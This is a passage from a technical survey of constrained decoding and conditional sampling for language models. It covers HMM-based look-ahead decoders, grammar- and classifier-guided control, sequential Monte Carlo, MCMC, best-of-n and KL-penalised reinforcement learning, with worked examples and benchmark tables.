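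During generation, the program keeps track of how probable each hidden state is, given the prefix so far. The estimate is the average of the table's entries, weighted by these probabilities:

ĥ(s) = Σ P(z | s) · B(k, z, a)

The predictions of a hidden Markov model (HMM) depend on the prefix only through the hidden state, unlike those of a large language model. A table indexed by hidden state and automaton state can therefore hold the HMM's exact probabilities of satisfying the constraint.

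The table also takes the length limit into account. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair masking. Ordinary masks let a model keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. To prevent this, a backward pass need only record whether the automaton can reach an accepting state in the remaining tokens. The paper also multiplies an HMM by the automaton and uses the result as the starting point for sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights samples to correct the remaining error. This method needed far fewer parallel texts than masking to approach the conditional distribution.

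### A keyword with three positions left

Suppose that a text must contain a certain one-token keyword, which has not appeared yet, and that three positions are left. The surrogate emits the keyword with probability 0.1 at every position, and the base model gives it probability 0.02 now. If the keyword comes now, the constraint is satisfied, so ĥ = 1. If any other token comes, the surrogate has two more chances, and ĥ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The corrected probability of the keyword is

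0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.19) ≈ 0.10

The correction makes the keyword about five times as likely as it is under the base model. If the keyword still has not appeared by the last position, ĥ is 0 for every other token, so the keyword's probability is 1, even if it fits badly.

If the base model would give the keyword probability 0.02 at each of the three positions, its first appearance is distributed as follows.

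| Position | Masking | Surrogate | Conditional distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.340 |
| Second | 0.020 | 0.153 | 0.333 |
| Third | 0.960 | 0.750 | 0.327 |

The keyword always appears with every method, but masking puts it in the last position 96% of the time, when it should be there in about a third of texts. The surrogate reduces the total variation distance from the conditional distribution from 0.63 to 0.42. Some error remains because the surrogate overestimates the keyword's probability at each later step by a factor of five, which makes waiting look safer than it is. A surrogate that underestimated this probability by a factor of five, at 0.004 per step, would put the keyword in the first position 72% of the time.

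Zhang, Kung and colleagues show the effect on real text by requiring a sentence to end with "in the park". Guidance, a masking library, produced an incoherent fragment ending "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

The method guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraint, but not that they occur in the right proportions. The constraint holds because ĥ is exactly zero for any token after which no valid ending fits in the remaining length. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate for this, but it must give some valid text a positive probability. The proportions are right only if, at each step, the surrogate's estimates for the possible next tokens are proportional to the base model's true probabilities of satisfying the constraint after those tokens.

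GeLaTo's derivation explicitly relies on a related assumption, that satisfying the constraint neither helps nor hinders fluency, given the text so far. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if developers have already trained the base model to use keywords listed in its prompt. For such models, they replace the product with a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities, and tune the weight. This still guarantees the keywords, but the formula no longer approximates Bayes' theorem.

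### Giving the surrogate a better view of the prefix

HMMs are poor at using context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely to come next, but it barely changed the predictions of an HMM distilled from OpenAI's GPT-2 Large (2019).

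Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), splits the surrogate into two parts, using the base model to encode the prefix and an HMM to predict the rest of the text. A small added layer converts the base model's existing internal representation of the prefix into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM then predicts the future as before. All prefixes share the same HMM, so the program still fills in the backward table only once. LTLA also avoids running the base model separately for each candidate token, because a single HMM step updates the hidden-state probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Generation took 14% longer than with the base model alone.

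LTLA lowered the surrogate's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by roughly 10–15%. For the next token alone, the reduction was 60%. The benefit fades further ahead because any HMM carries information about the prefix only through its hidden state. The information shared between prefix and continuation therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, which is 10 bits for 1,024 states.

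The usual test for these systems is CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a natural sentence using all of the three to five given concepts, in any inflected form. For "car", "snow" and "drive", an acceptable answer is "the car drove through the snow". BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure the overlap between the output and human-written sentences, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. All the systems below control versions of GPT-2.

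| Method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Outputs that use every concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | 24.6 | not reported | 47.0% |
| NADO (development set) | 30.8 | 16.1 | 88.8% |
| GeLaTo | 29.0 | 15.5 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | 31.5 | 16.2 | 100% |
| LTLA | 32.1 | 16.8 | 100% |

FUDGE and NADO missed concepts even with base models trained to write sentences from given keywords. The gain from LTLA's better surrogate is smaller than Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest. They compare LTLA with a "standard HMM" that has the same scores as GeLaTo, and LTLA is 3.1 BLEU points ahead. But LTLA is only 0.6 points ahead of the published score for Ctrl-G, which also uses a standard HMM.

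These scores also provide little evidence about whether a system samples from the conditional distribution, because a system that always gave the same excellent sentence for each set of concepts would score very well. LTLA generated candidate sentences with beam search, which keeps the most promising partial texts at each step, then chose the candidate to which the base model assigned the highest probability.

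In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G to control TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in a story-editing task. The inserted text had to include given phrases and keep to a given length. Human judges compared the results with those of larger models. The share of outputs that were both fluent and compliant was over 30% higher than for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. GPT-4's quality fell as the constraints became more complex, while Ctrl-G's did not.

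### Nested structures

A finite automaton can't recognize nested formats such as JSON unless a length limit bounds the nesting depth. With such a limit, Ctrl-G could in principle use an automaton with one state for every possible stack of unfinished structures. But two types of bracket allow over a million stacks of height 20, and each extra level doubles the number.

Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) avoid this growth in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*. Their method, PASTA-G, covers LR(k) grammars, which a parser can process from left to right while looking at most k symbols ahead. Data formats and programming languages often have such grammars. The parser accepts a text when its stack is empty, and it can empty the stack only from the top down. PASTA-G therefore computes, for each stack symbol, the probability that the HMM generates exactly u tokens that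 lead the parser to remove it, along with the states in which the HMM and parser end up. It then combines these results symbol by symbol to get the probability of clearing a whole stack, summing over every way of dividing the remaining tokens among the symbols. The computation time grows polynomially with the text's length.

This does not contradict the hardness result for general context-free grammars, because that difficulty came from ambiguity and LR(k) grammars are never ambiguous.

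Scribner and colleagues checked PASTA-G on balanced brackets by listing every possible continuation for texts of up to 10 tokens, and the probabilities matched exactly. They also found that Ctrl-G's running time grew exponentially with length, while PASTA-G's grew quadratically. However, they tested only one type of bracket, where a more compact automaton that records only the current depth would have kept Ctrl-G fast. This would not work with two or more types. The surrogates were small random HMMs, so the experiment verifies the calculation but doesn't show how well PASTA-G would steer a real language model. Using it with one would also require matching the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols, which remains an unsolved problem.

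Özgü and colleagues' system, SHIM, uses no surrogate. Masking software already tracks its position in the grammar, and SHIM uses this information to predict future validity. Its inputs are the candidate token, the state of the parser, which tracks the structure of the text, and the state of the lexer, which groups characters into the grammar's basic symbols. It needs both states because a model's tokens often split these symbols. Suppose the model has written "(" and then "bv" in a language whose operators include "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". The parser's state will not change until an operator is complete, but the lexer has already narrowed the possibilities to these three.

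To train SHIM for a grammar, the program draws 1,000 unconstrained completions from the base model. Every token in a completion becomes a training example, labelled by whether the finished text was valid. A logistic regression or small neural network then learns to predict the label, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by its predictions. The mask stays in place, so every finished text is still valid.

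On the 14 program-synthesis grammars described earlier, the average results were as follows. Online sampling here means Park and colleagues' method.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Online sampling | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM's divergence was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's and about a tenth of online sampling's. Online sampling did worse than masking partly because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, and it can need thousands. All versions of SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. The logistic regression version was faster than masking, probably because it steers the model away from choices that force long endings.

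Masking was still closer to the conditional distribution than the neural network on three of the 14 grammars, and closer than either version on one of four database-query tasks, the only one that required joining tables. SHIM gives the same prediction for all prefixes that share its features, although the base model may continue them differently. SHIM also needs enough valid texts from the base model to learn from. If only 1% of completions are valid, the 1,000 training texts contain about ten valid ones, and for the bracket language in the previous section they would almost certainly contain none.

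### Attributes of meaning

No automaton can recognise an insulting or cheerful text. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck's system, TRACE, keeps the HMM but replaces the automaton with a simple classifier, which gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens. Because the score is a product, the program can use the same kind of backward calculation as before to find the average score of the HMM's possible continuations from each hidden state. It uses this average as the estimate.

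A product of token weights cannot capture anything that depends on how words combine, and Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately. But TRACE reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large more than the methods that used such classifiers on unfinished texts. Weng and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It was 25.4% without control, 21.7% with GeDi, 12.8% with DExperts and 2.6% with TRACE. TRACE increased generation time by about 10%, and learning a new attribute takes about ten seconds because only the token weights change.

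A further adjustment reduced the share to 1.6% by exaggerating the differences between high and low estimates during generation. This makes control stricter but moves the target away from the distribution conditioned on the classifier's original score. Perplexity under a larger model was 25.6 without control, 27.5 with TRACE and 29.8 with the adjustment. Replacing the HMM with LTLA's improved surrogate reduced the share of prompts slightly further, to 1.5%.

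*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* keeps a full neural classifier and simplifies the calculation around it. For each likely next token, the method, called SConE, generates one rough continuation using a small auxiliary model. It then considers variations on this continuation, treating the choice of word at each position as independent of the others. The gradient of the classifier, which indicates how its score would respond to small changes in the input, gives an approximate score for all the variations together:

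average score ≈ φ(y) + ∇φ(y) · (average embedding − embedding of y)

Here y is the sampled continuation, φ is the classifier, and an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a text to the classifier. The estimate uses one sample and one run of the classifier instead of many. It is reliable only where the classifier's output changes roughly in proportion to changes in the embedding, and only for continuations similar to the sampled one.

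With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and ten continuations per prompt, SConE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 37.25% to 0.25%. Generating several texts and keeping the one that the classifier rated least toxic reduced it to 2.75%. The experiment used the same classifier to steer the model and to evaluate the results, so some of the improvement may come from texts that the classifier wrongly rates as non-toxic. When used to increase toxicity instead, SConE raised the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 93.75%, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 12.2 to 23.9.

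### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank independently, keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. Masking out invalid tokens at each position separately does not guarantee that the whole text satisfies the constraint. For example, if the text must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so the masks must allow a full stop in either position. The model can then choose a full stop for both and produce "..", which is not a number.

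*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this. Because the model's predictions for different positions are independent at a given step, a backward pass through the automaton can sum the probabilities of all valid ways to fill the blanks. The program then samples a complete valid text in exact proportion to its probability under those predictions. Sampling the positions one by one more than doubled generation time. A faster version added only 4% by first drawing the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then dividing each half the same way in parallel.

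Constraints improved accuracy most when the program sampled tokens at random instead of taking the most likely ones. In a test of calling software functions, Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, gave the right call 22.3% of the time without constraints and 69.0% with them. When it took the most likely tokens, accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 71.5%. Part of the improvement on other tasks came from the constraint itself. In a number puzzle, accuracy reached 100%, but the automaton allowed only correct calculations that ended in the target number. The results for small Sudoku grids are more informative because the automaton enforced only the layout and the given cells, and accuracy still rose from 36.4% to 92.4%.

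Each step samples exactly from the model's predictions for that step, conditioned on the constraint, but the finished texts do not follow the diffusion model's own conditional distribution, which Dang and Ermon state is intractable to sample from exactly. Like the HMM in Ctrl-G, the independent predictions approximate the model's future behaviour and are used to estimate how likely each choice is to lead to a text that satisfies the constraint. They don't account for how later steps adapt to tokens already chosen, so these estimates can be wrong even though every output is valid.

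## How can one sample from the conditional distribution without computing it?

Those decoders don't correct errors in their estimates of future validity, so the errors stay in the output. Monte Carlo methods correct for them by drawing texts from a distribution that is easy to sample, then deciding which to keep by comparing each text's probability under that distribution with its score under the target. They don't need to compute Z, because it is the same for every text and cancels when two texts are compared. However, they have to generate several texts to return one, and their output generally matches the target distribution exactly only in the limit of infinitely many generated texts.

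### Weighting masked texts

Importance sampling draws N complete texts from a proposal distribution q and gives each one the importance weight

w(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)

It then returns one of the N texts, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Texts that the proposal produces too often get lower weights than texts it produces too rarely.

The weight is simple when masking is the proposal and the constraint is hard. Masking divides p(x) by m, the total base probability of the valid tokens, at each step, so the weight is the product of these totals:

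w(x) = m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ

Masking software already computes these numbers, so the correction costs almost nothing per text.

In the example with 17 binary strings, the mask removes half the probability at four of the steps that produce 00000, so this string has weight 1/16. Every other string has weight 1. These weights cancel the excess of 00000 among masked samples. The average weight of masked samples is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1 = 17/32, which is Z, so importance sampling also estimates Z.

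The correction is incomplete when N is small. If both of two draws are 00000, the program must return it, however low its weight. The conditional distribution gives 00000 a probability of 5.9%, but importance sampling returns it 50% of the time with one draw, 27.9% with two and 7.2% with ten.

Other targets need far more draws. Loula and colleagues note that the number required for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. In the bracket language discussed earlier, almost all of the conditional probability is on the empty string, which masking produces about once in 20,000 samples. Ten masked samples would almost certainly not include it, and weighting cannot recover a text that the program never drew. Rejection sampling would need far more draws, about 70 million.

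### Growing several texts together

Importance sampling finishes every text before it uses the weights, even if some of the texts were nearly hopeless after a few words. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the weights along the way. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to Meta's LLaMA models. The program keeps N partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

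1. Extend: draw a next token for each particle from the proposal, for instance by masking.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by the correction for that token, which for masking is m(s).
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then give them all equal weight. Promising particles get copied, and others disappear.

With many particles, the share of binary strings that start with 0 is 1/2 after the first digit. Each later digit halves the weight of these strings, so resampling reduces their share to 1/3, then 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, the correct value.

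Lew and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt beginning "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. With masking, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which satisfies the ban so far but has hardly any good continuation. Almost all of the model's probability is then on forbidden tokens, so m(s) is tiny and SMC would probably drop the particle. With SMC, the model produced fluent sentences of short words.

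Beam search also keeps several partial texts, but it looks for the single most probable text. With a wide beam, it completed the same prompt with just "no". That answer has a probability of about one in 125,000, but each long answer is even less likely because the model spreads its probability over a huge number of them. Widening the beam strengthens this bias toward short texts, whereas adding particles to SMC brings its output closer to the conditional distribution.

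The proposal affects how many particles SMC needs, but not the distribution it approaches. Lew and colleagues tested this by looking for a continuation that was likely under both of two prompts. Drawing tokens using both prompts worked better than drawing them from one prompt and using the other only to weight the particles, although both versions had the same target distribution.

### Cheap checks in the mask, costly checks in the weights

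A mask needs a verdict on every token in the vocabulary, which is affordable for a grammar but not for a test that runs a program. Weights need only one verdict per particle. Loula and colleagues therefore put cheap checks in the mask and costly ones in the weights. If Φ is now the costly potential alone, and token v follows the prefix s, the weight changes as follows:

w ← w · m(s) · Φ(sv) / Φ(s)

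Dividing by Φ(s) prevents double counting, because the weight already includes the score of the earlier prefix. A slow check doesn't need to run at every token. For Python programs, each particle advances one line at a time, and the check runs the finished statements and sets its weight to zero if they raise an error.

Loula and colleagues tried this on four tasks.

| Task | Base model | Check in the mask | Check in the weights |
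| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal inference: state a goal in a planning language | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the language | Simulate a correct plan and compare the result with the stated goal |
| Molecules: write a drug-like molecule | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the chemical notation | Validate the partial molecule |
| Data science: write Python code | Llama 3 70B | None | Run the code on a test case |
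| Text-to-SQL: turn a question into a database query | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | SQL grammar | Check that each column belongs to a queried table |

They compared the full method with versions that lacked some of its parts, using ten particles. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored for drug-likeness from 0 to 1 using a standard formula.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
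| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking with weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking with weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking with costly check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking with weights and costly check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

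Correcting the distortion from masking improved scores by only 0.038 on text-to-SQL and 0.039 on molecules. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking causes less distortion in these tasks than in ordinary prose. The checks that take more computation helped much more, partly because they add new information. For example, simulating a correct plan rules out many wrong goals.

The methods in the last two rows use the same checks and have the same target, so comparing them shows the effect of resampling. Resampling raised the score on every task except text-to-SQL. On three tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling did with ten times as many particles. The checks that take more compute rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

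*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* divides the checking in the same way for language teaching. If a tutor's reply must use "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, a quick pattern match rewards partial replies that contain "enjoy", and a full grammatical analysis checks the finished reply. With these checks, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters used the required construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. However, the program always returned the particle with the highest weight, so this result shows how often replies met the constraint, not whether they followed the conditional distribution. Sampling from that distribution would require choosing among the particles at random, in proportion to their weights.

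### Learning which beginnings are promising

Some properties leave no early trace that a hand-written check could catch. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network to supply the missing signal. Its output ψ(s), the twist function, estimates the average final potential of the texts that the base model would write after the prefix s. For a hard constraint, the best possible twist is future validity. SMC weights partial texts by ψ and replaces it with the real potential at the last step:

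w ← w · [p(v | s) / q(v | s)] · [ψ(sv) / ψ(s)]

Multiplying these factors over a whole text cancels every intermediate ψ. A bad twist therefore makes SMC inefficient, but does not change the distribution it approaches as the number of particles grows. In the look-ahead decoders from the previous section, a bad estimate can change the distribution they sample from.

Zhao and colleagues' training method raises the twist ψ on the beginnings of texts drawn from the target, and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist makes likely. This requires samples from the target, which the user does not yet have. If texts with the desired property are common enough, rejection sampling can supply them. Otherwise, the method uses weighted samples generated with its own imperfect twist, which improves during training.

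In one test, a model trained on children's stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" so that a classifier was more than 99% sure the story was toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling from the base model usually found no such story, while SMC with learned twists came close to the exact conditional distribution. Using the twists to choose tokens as well as to weight particles reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude.

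Learned twists were much less accurate when the model had to write 15 tokens leading up to a given ten-token ending. The KL divergence of the target from the twisted proposal averaged 8.9 nats, compared with 1.1 for a milder version of the toxicity task. By the exponential rule, the first task would need thousands of particles and the second about three.

A new constraint usually requires training a new network on text that the base model must first generate. For the fixed endings, Zhao and colleagues avoided this by training a single network that takes the desired ending as an input. Loula and colleagues and Lipkin and colleagues both cite the resources needed for training as a reason to use hand-written checks instead.

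### Sampling without checking the whole vocabulary

Lipkin and colleagues remove the need to sort checks into cheap and costly. Their method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, reproduces the masked distribution while checking only a few tokens, so even a slow check can guide every step. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. Draw a token from the base model's next-token probabilities and check it. If it is invalid, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The first valid token, v, becomes the next token of the text.
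2. Record the number of rejected tokens, n₀, and their total base probability, r₀.
3. Keep drawing in the same way, without restoring the rejected tokens, until a valid token comes up again. This may be v itself. Record the number of new rejections, n₁.
4. Estimate m(s), the total base probability of the valid tokens, as (1 − r₀) / (n₀ + n₁ + 1).

SMC needs m(s) for its weights, and the second round of draws serves only to estimate it. Individual estimates are often wrong, but they are right on average, which is enough for SMC to approach the correct target.

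In the binary string example, the errors average out. After a first digit of 0, only another 0 is valid, so m(s) = 1/2. If both rounds draw 0 on the first try, which has probability 1/4, the estimate is 1. If only the second round draws a 1 first, which has probability 1/4, the estimate is 1/2. If the first round draws a 1, which has probability 1/2, the estimate is (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. The average estimate is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which equals m(s).

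The method typically checks two or three tokens per step. Steps take longer when individual invalid tokens are about as probable as all the valid tokens together. In a pattern-matching task where Lipkin and colleagues could also run ordinary masking with the same checker, masking took 6.91 seconds per text and the adaptive method took 0.13 seconds.

The next table gives the score and the average number of seconds per problem for five methods. "Masked" uses the adaptive method without weights. "Sample and verify" draws ten complete texts from the base model and discards the invalid ones. "Filtered SMC" draws ten particles from the base model and drops each one when it breaks the constraint. "Adaptive SMC" combines the new method with weights and resampling, and uses five particles.

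| Method | Text-to-SQL | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.530 (0.79 s) | 0.683 (2.37 s) | 0.032 (1.07 s) | 0.150 (0.52 s) | 0.570 (0.10 s) |
| Masked | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.993 (0.13 s) |
| Sample and verify | 0.600 (2.76 s) | 0.845 (6.24 s) | 0.205 (4.55 s) | 0.539 (1.96 s) | 0.781 (0.28 s) |
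| Filtered SMC | 0.596 (2.89 s) | 0.866 (6.31 s) | 0.479 (3.20 s) | 0.549 (2.04 s) | 0.796 (0.20 s) |
| Adaptive SMC | 0.608 (5.33 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

Adaptive SMC clearly beats sampling and verifying on goal inference and pattern matching. On text-to-SQL and JSON, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap, and adaptive SMC takes nearly twice as long. The JSON score measures only whether the document fits the required schema. Adaptive SMC scores below 1 on it because its checker processes the document as the model writes it, and can detect some violations only at the end.

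These scores do not reflect one advantage of sampling and verifying, which is rejection sampling with a fixed budget. Whenever at least one of the ten texts passes, a random choice among those that pass follows the conditional distribution exactly, whereas SMC with five particles only approximates it. For constraints that the base model often satisfies unaided, sampling and verifying is therefore both the simplest method and the one that follows the conditional distribution most closely.

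### Removing known failures

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts by treating every continuation as potentially valid. Each time it samples an invalid text, it subtracts that text's probability from the model. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes this as sampling without replacement. Suppose that AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, and only AA is forbidden. After ASAp has drawn AA once and removed it, each of the other three has probability 1/3, which is the correct conditional probability.

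ASAp works well when a few invalid texts hold most of the forbidden probability. It fails when there are very many invalid texts, because it has to discover each one separately. If each token has a 1% chance of being an error, only about one in 150 500-token texts is free of errors, and nearly all the others differ from each other.

Melcer and colleagues asked a model to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", and allowed each method 2,000 runs of the model. In their example, ASAp got no further than "History of Intelligence", and masking produced a full paragraph with misspellings such as "computionl". Their own method, which goes back only part of the way after an error and keeps the rest of the text, wrote a readable paragraph but does not sample exactly from the conditional distribution.

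While ASAp is still learning, its estimates can be badly unbalanced because it may have explored the failures that follow one token but not those that follow another. In a test generating scripts for the SQLite database, its first 100 outputs were further from the conditional distribution than masked outputs were, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*.

### Revising a finished text

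That paper's own solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises one complete text. It starts from a masked sample x. At each step, it cuts the text at a random point, writes a new ending by masking, and accepts the revised text x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [p(x) · q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Both texts are valid, so Z cancels. If the program always rewrites the whole text, the ratio is that of the importance weights, w(x′)/w(x). In the binary example, the program always accepts a move from 00000 to another string, but accepts a move back only one time in 16. The chance of ending on 00000 falls from 50% to 26.6% after one step, and is within 0.1 percentage points of the correct 5.9% after ten steps.

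Every intermediate text satisfies the constraint, and the distribution never gets further from the target as the chain runs. On program-synthesis and parsing tasks, ten steps of rewriting the whole text reduced the measured KL divergence to about a fifth of its value under masking. Reusing part of the current text was less effective.

The researchers also used the generated texts as starting points for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. Only two of 500 unconstrained samples were valid SQLite scripts. An hour of fuzzing from 100 masked samples reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 33.7% for the best version of Markov chain Monte Carlo. With just two steps, Markov chain Monte Carlo reached about the same coverage as masking. Of the three versions, the one with the best coverage was also the furthest from the conditional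 distribution, although the differences were small.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows in advance how many steps it needs. If masking almost never proposes the texts that hold most of the conditional probability, the chain can run for a long time without reaching one.

### Keeping the best of n

A simpler method for graded preferences draws n texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than x. The text x wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so, ignoring ties, best-of-n returns it with probability

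n · p(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = n · p(x) · exp[(n − 1) log F(x)]

The best-of-n distribution is an exponential tilt of the base model, but it uses the logarithm of the text's rank, log F(x), instead of its score, r(x). It matches the tilt by exp(r/β) only to the extent that log F(x) increases linearly with r(x). Two scoring functions that rank texts identically give identical results under best-of-n, even if one of them gives the top texts scores barely above average.

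If one draws n texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Moving the output far from the base model therefore takes many samples. The method also has no fixed target, because a larger n always strengthens the preference for high scores, including mistakenly high ones. Choosing among the n texts in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the score, makes the method importance sampling, and a larger n then gives a better approximation to one chosen target.

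### Rewards and diffusion models

In 2026, researchers extended SMC to rewards for reasoning and to models that do not write from left to right. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grow 16 particles one block of tokens at a time and weight them by a reward. When resampling duplicates a particle with a low reward, the program proposes a different last block and decides whether to accept it by generating two short continuations of each version. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 36.2% without control, 51.6% with ordinary reward-guided SMC and 60.4% with the revisions.

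On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 32.9% to 87.8%. Both the reward and the benchmark score come from running unit tests. If the two sets of tests overlap, the score measures how well the sampler finds code that passes known tests, which is easier than writing correct code without them.

The method is designed more to find good answers than to sample faithfully from a distribution. Its target raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which favours texts that were already likely. It also revises only low-reward particles, so a particle can move from a low reward to a high one but never back. The usual guarantee of convergence to the target requires moves in both directions to balance, so it does not apply here.

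*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) applies SMC to a diffusion language model, where each particle is a text with some positions still blank. For each particle, the program generates several candidates for the next filling-in step and estimates the future reward of each. It picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, and gives the particle the candidates' average weight. This average is a less noisy basis for resampling than a single candidate's weight.

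They tested the method by steering the model towards toxic text. The model wrote toxic text 0.3% of the time without control, 2.2% with best-of-n, 25% with ordinary SMC, and 39% with the method, using four particles and eight candidates per particle. They found a mistake in an earlier algorithm of the same name, which multiplies the weight by the new estimate of future reward at each step without dividing by the previous estimate. This counts the same reward repeatedly, so the algorithm samples the wrong distribution even with infinitely many particles.

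### When few particles are not enough

The guarantee for SMC applies as the number of particles grows, but the experiments above use between four and 16. Each round of resampling copies some particles and deletes others, so with so few, all the survivors soon descend from a single early particle and share its opening words. This happens even if the weights are equal and only chance decides which particles survive. By a standard calculation from population genetics, the common ancestor of ten particles is roughly 20 rounds back. If a program resampled at every token, ten finished texts of 200 tokens would typically be identical for about the first 180.

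Loula and colleagues limit duplication by resampling only when the weights are very uneven. They measure unevenness by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single particle dominates. They resample when it falls below a threshold such as N/3. Lew and colleagues extend each particle in several ways and then select N of the results without replacement, so none is selected twice. Neither method makes the particles in one run independent. Someone who wants 100 texts in the right proportions should run the sampler 100 times and take one text from each run, which takes 100 times as much computation as a single run.

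Sampling texts with a rare property still takes a lot of computation unless one can tell early which texts are likely to have it. If a check can be applied only to the finished text, all the particles have equal weight until the end, and SMC has no advantage over importance sampling. This is true of the happy-ending task described earlier, because the classifier scores only the last sentence. One draw in 200 succeeds, so without a trained twist or a better proposal, a user still has to generate about 200 stories for each one that passes.

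## Can a model be trained to become the conditional distribution?

Monte Carlo methods need extra computation for every output. With training, the extra computation happens beforehand. A developer adjusts the model's parameters until its ordinary samples follow the target distribution, and generating each text then takes no longer than before. In principle, a next-token model can represent any distribution over texts. To match the conditional distribution, it must follow the exact next-token rule, which requires learning future validity implicitly, even where computing it is intractable. Training usually produces an approximation, and the kind of approximation depends on the training objective.

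### Reward with a penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, a scoring function gives each one a reward r(x), and an update makes texts with high rewards more likely. Let π be the model in training and p the base model. The penalised objective from the first section is

average of r(x) over texts from π − β · KL(π ‖ p)

Its optimum is the exponential tilt t(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. To see why, note that log t(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π ‖ t) and rearranging gives

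average reward − β · KL(π ‖ p) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ t)

The term β log Z is the same for every π. The last term is zero when π equals t and lowers the total otherwise, so t is the only optimum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with base probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the second response's weight by e, which raises its probability to 0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) ≈ 0.23. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ and the probability is 0.9996.

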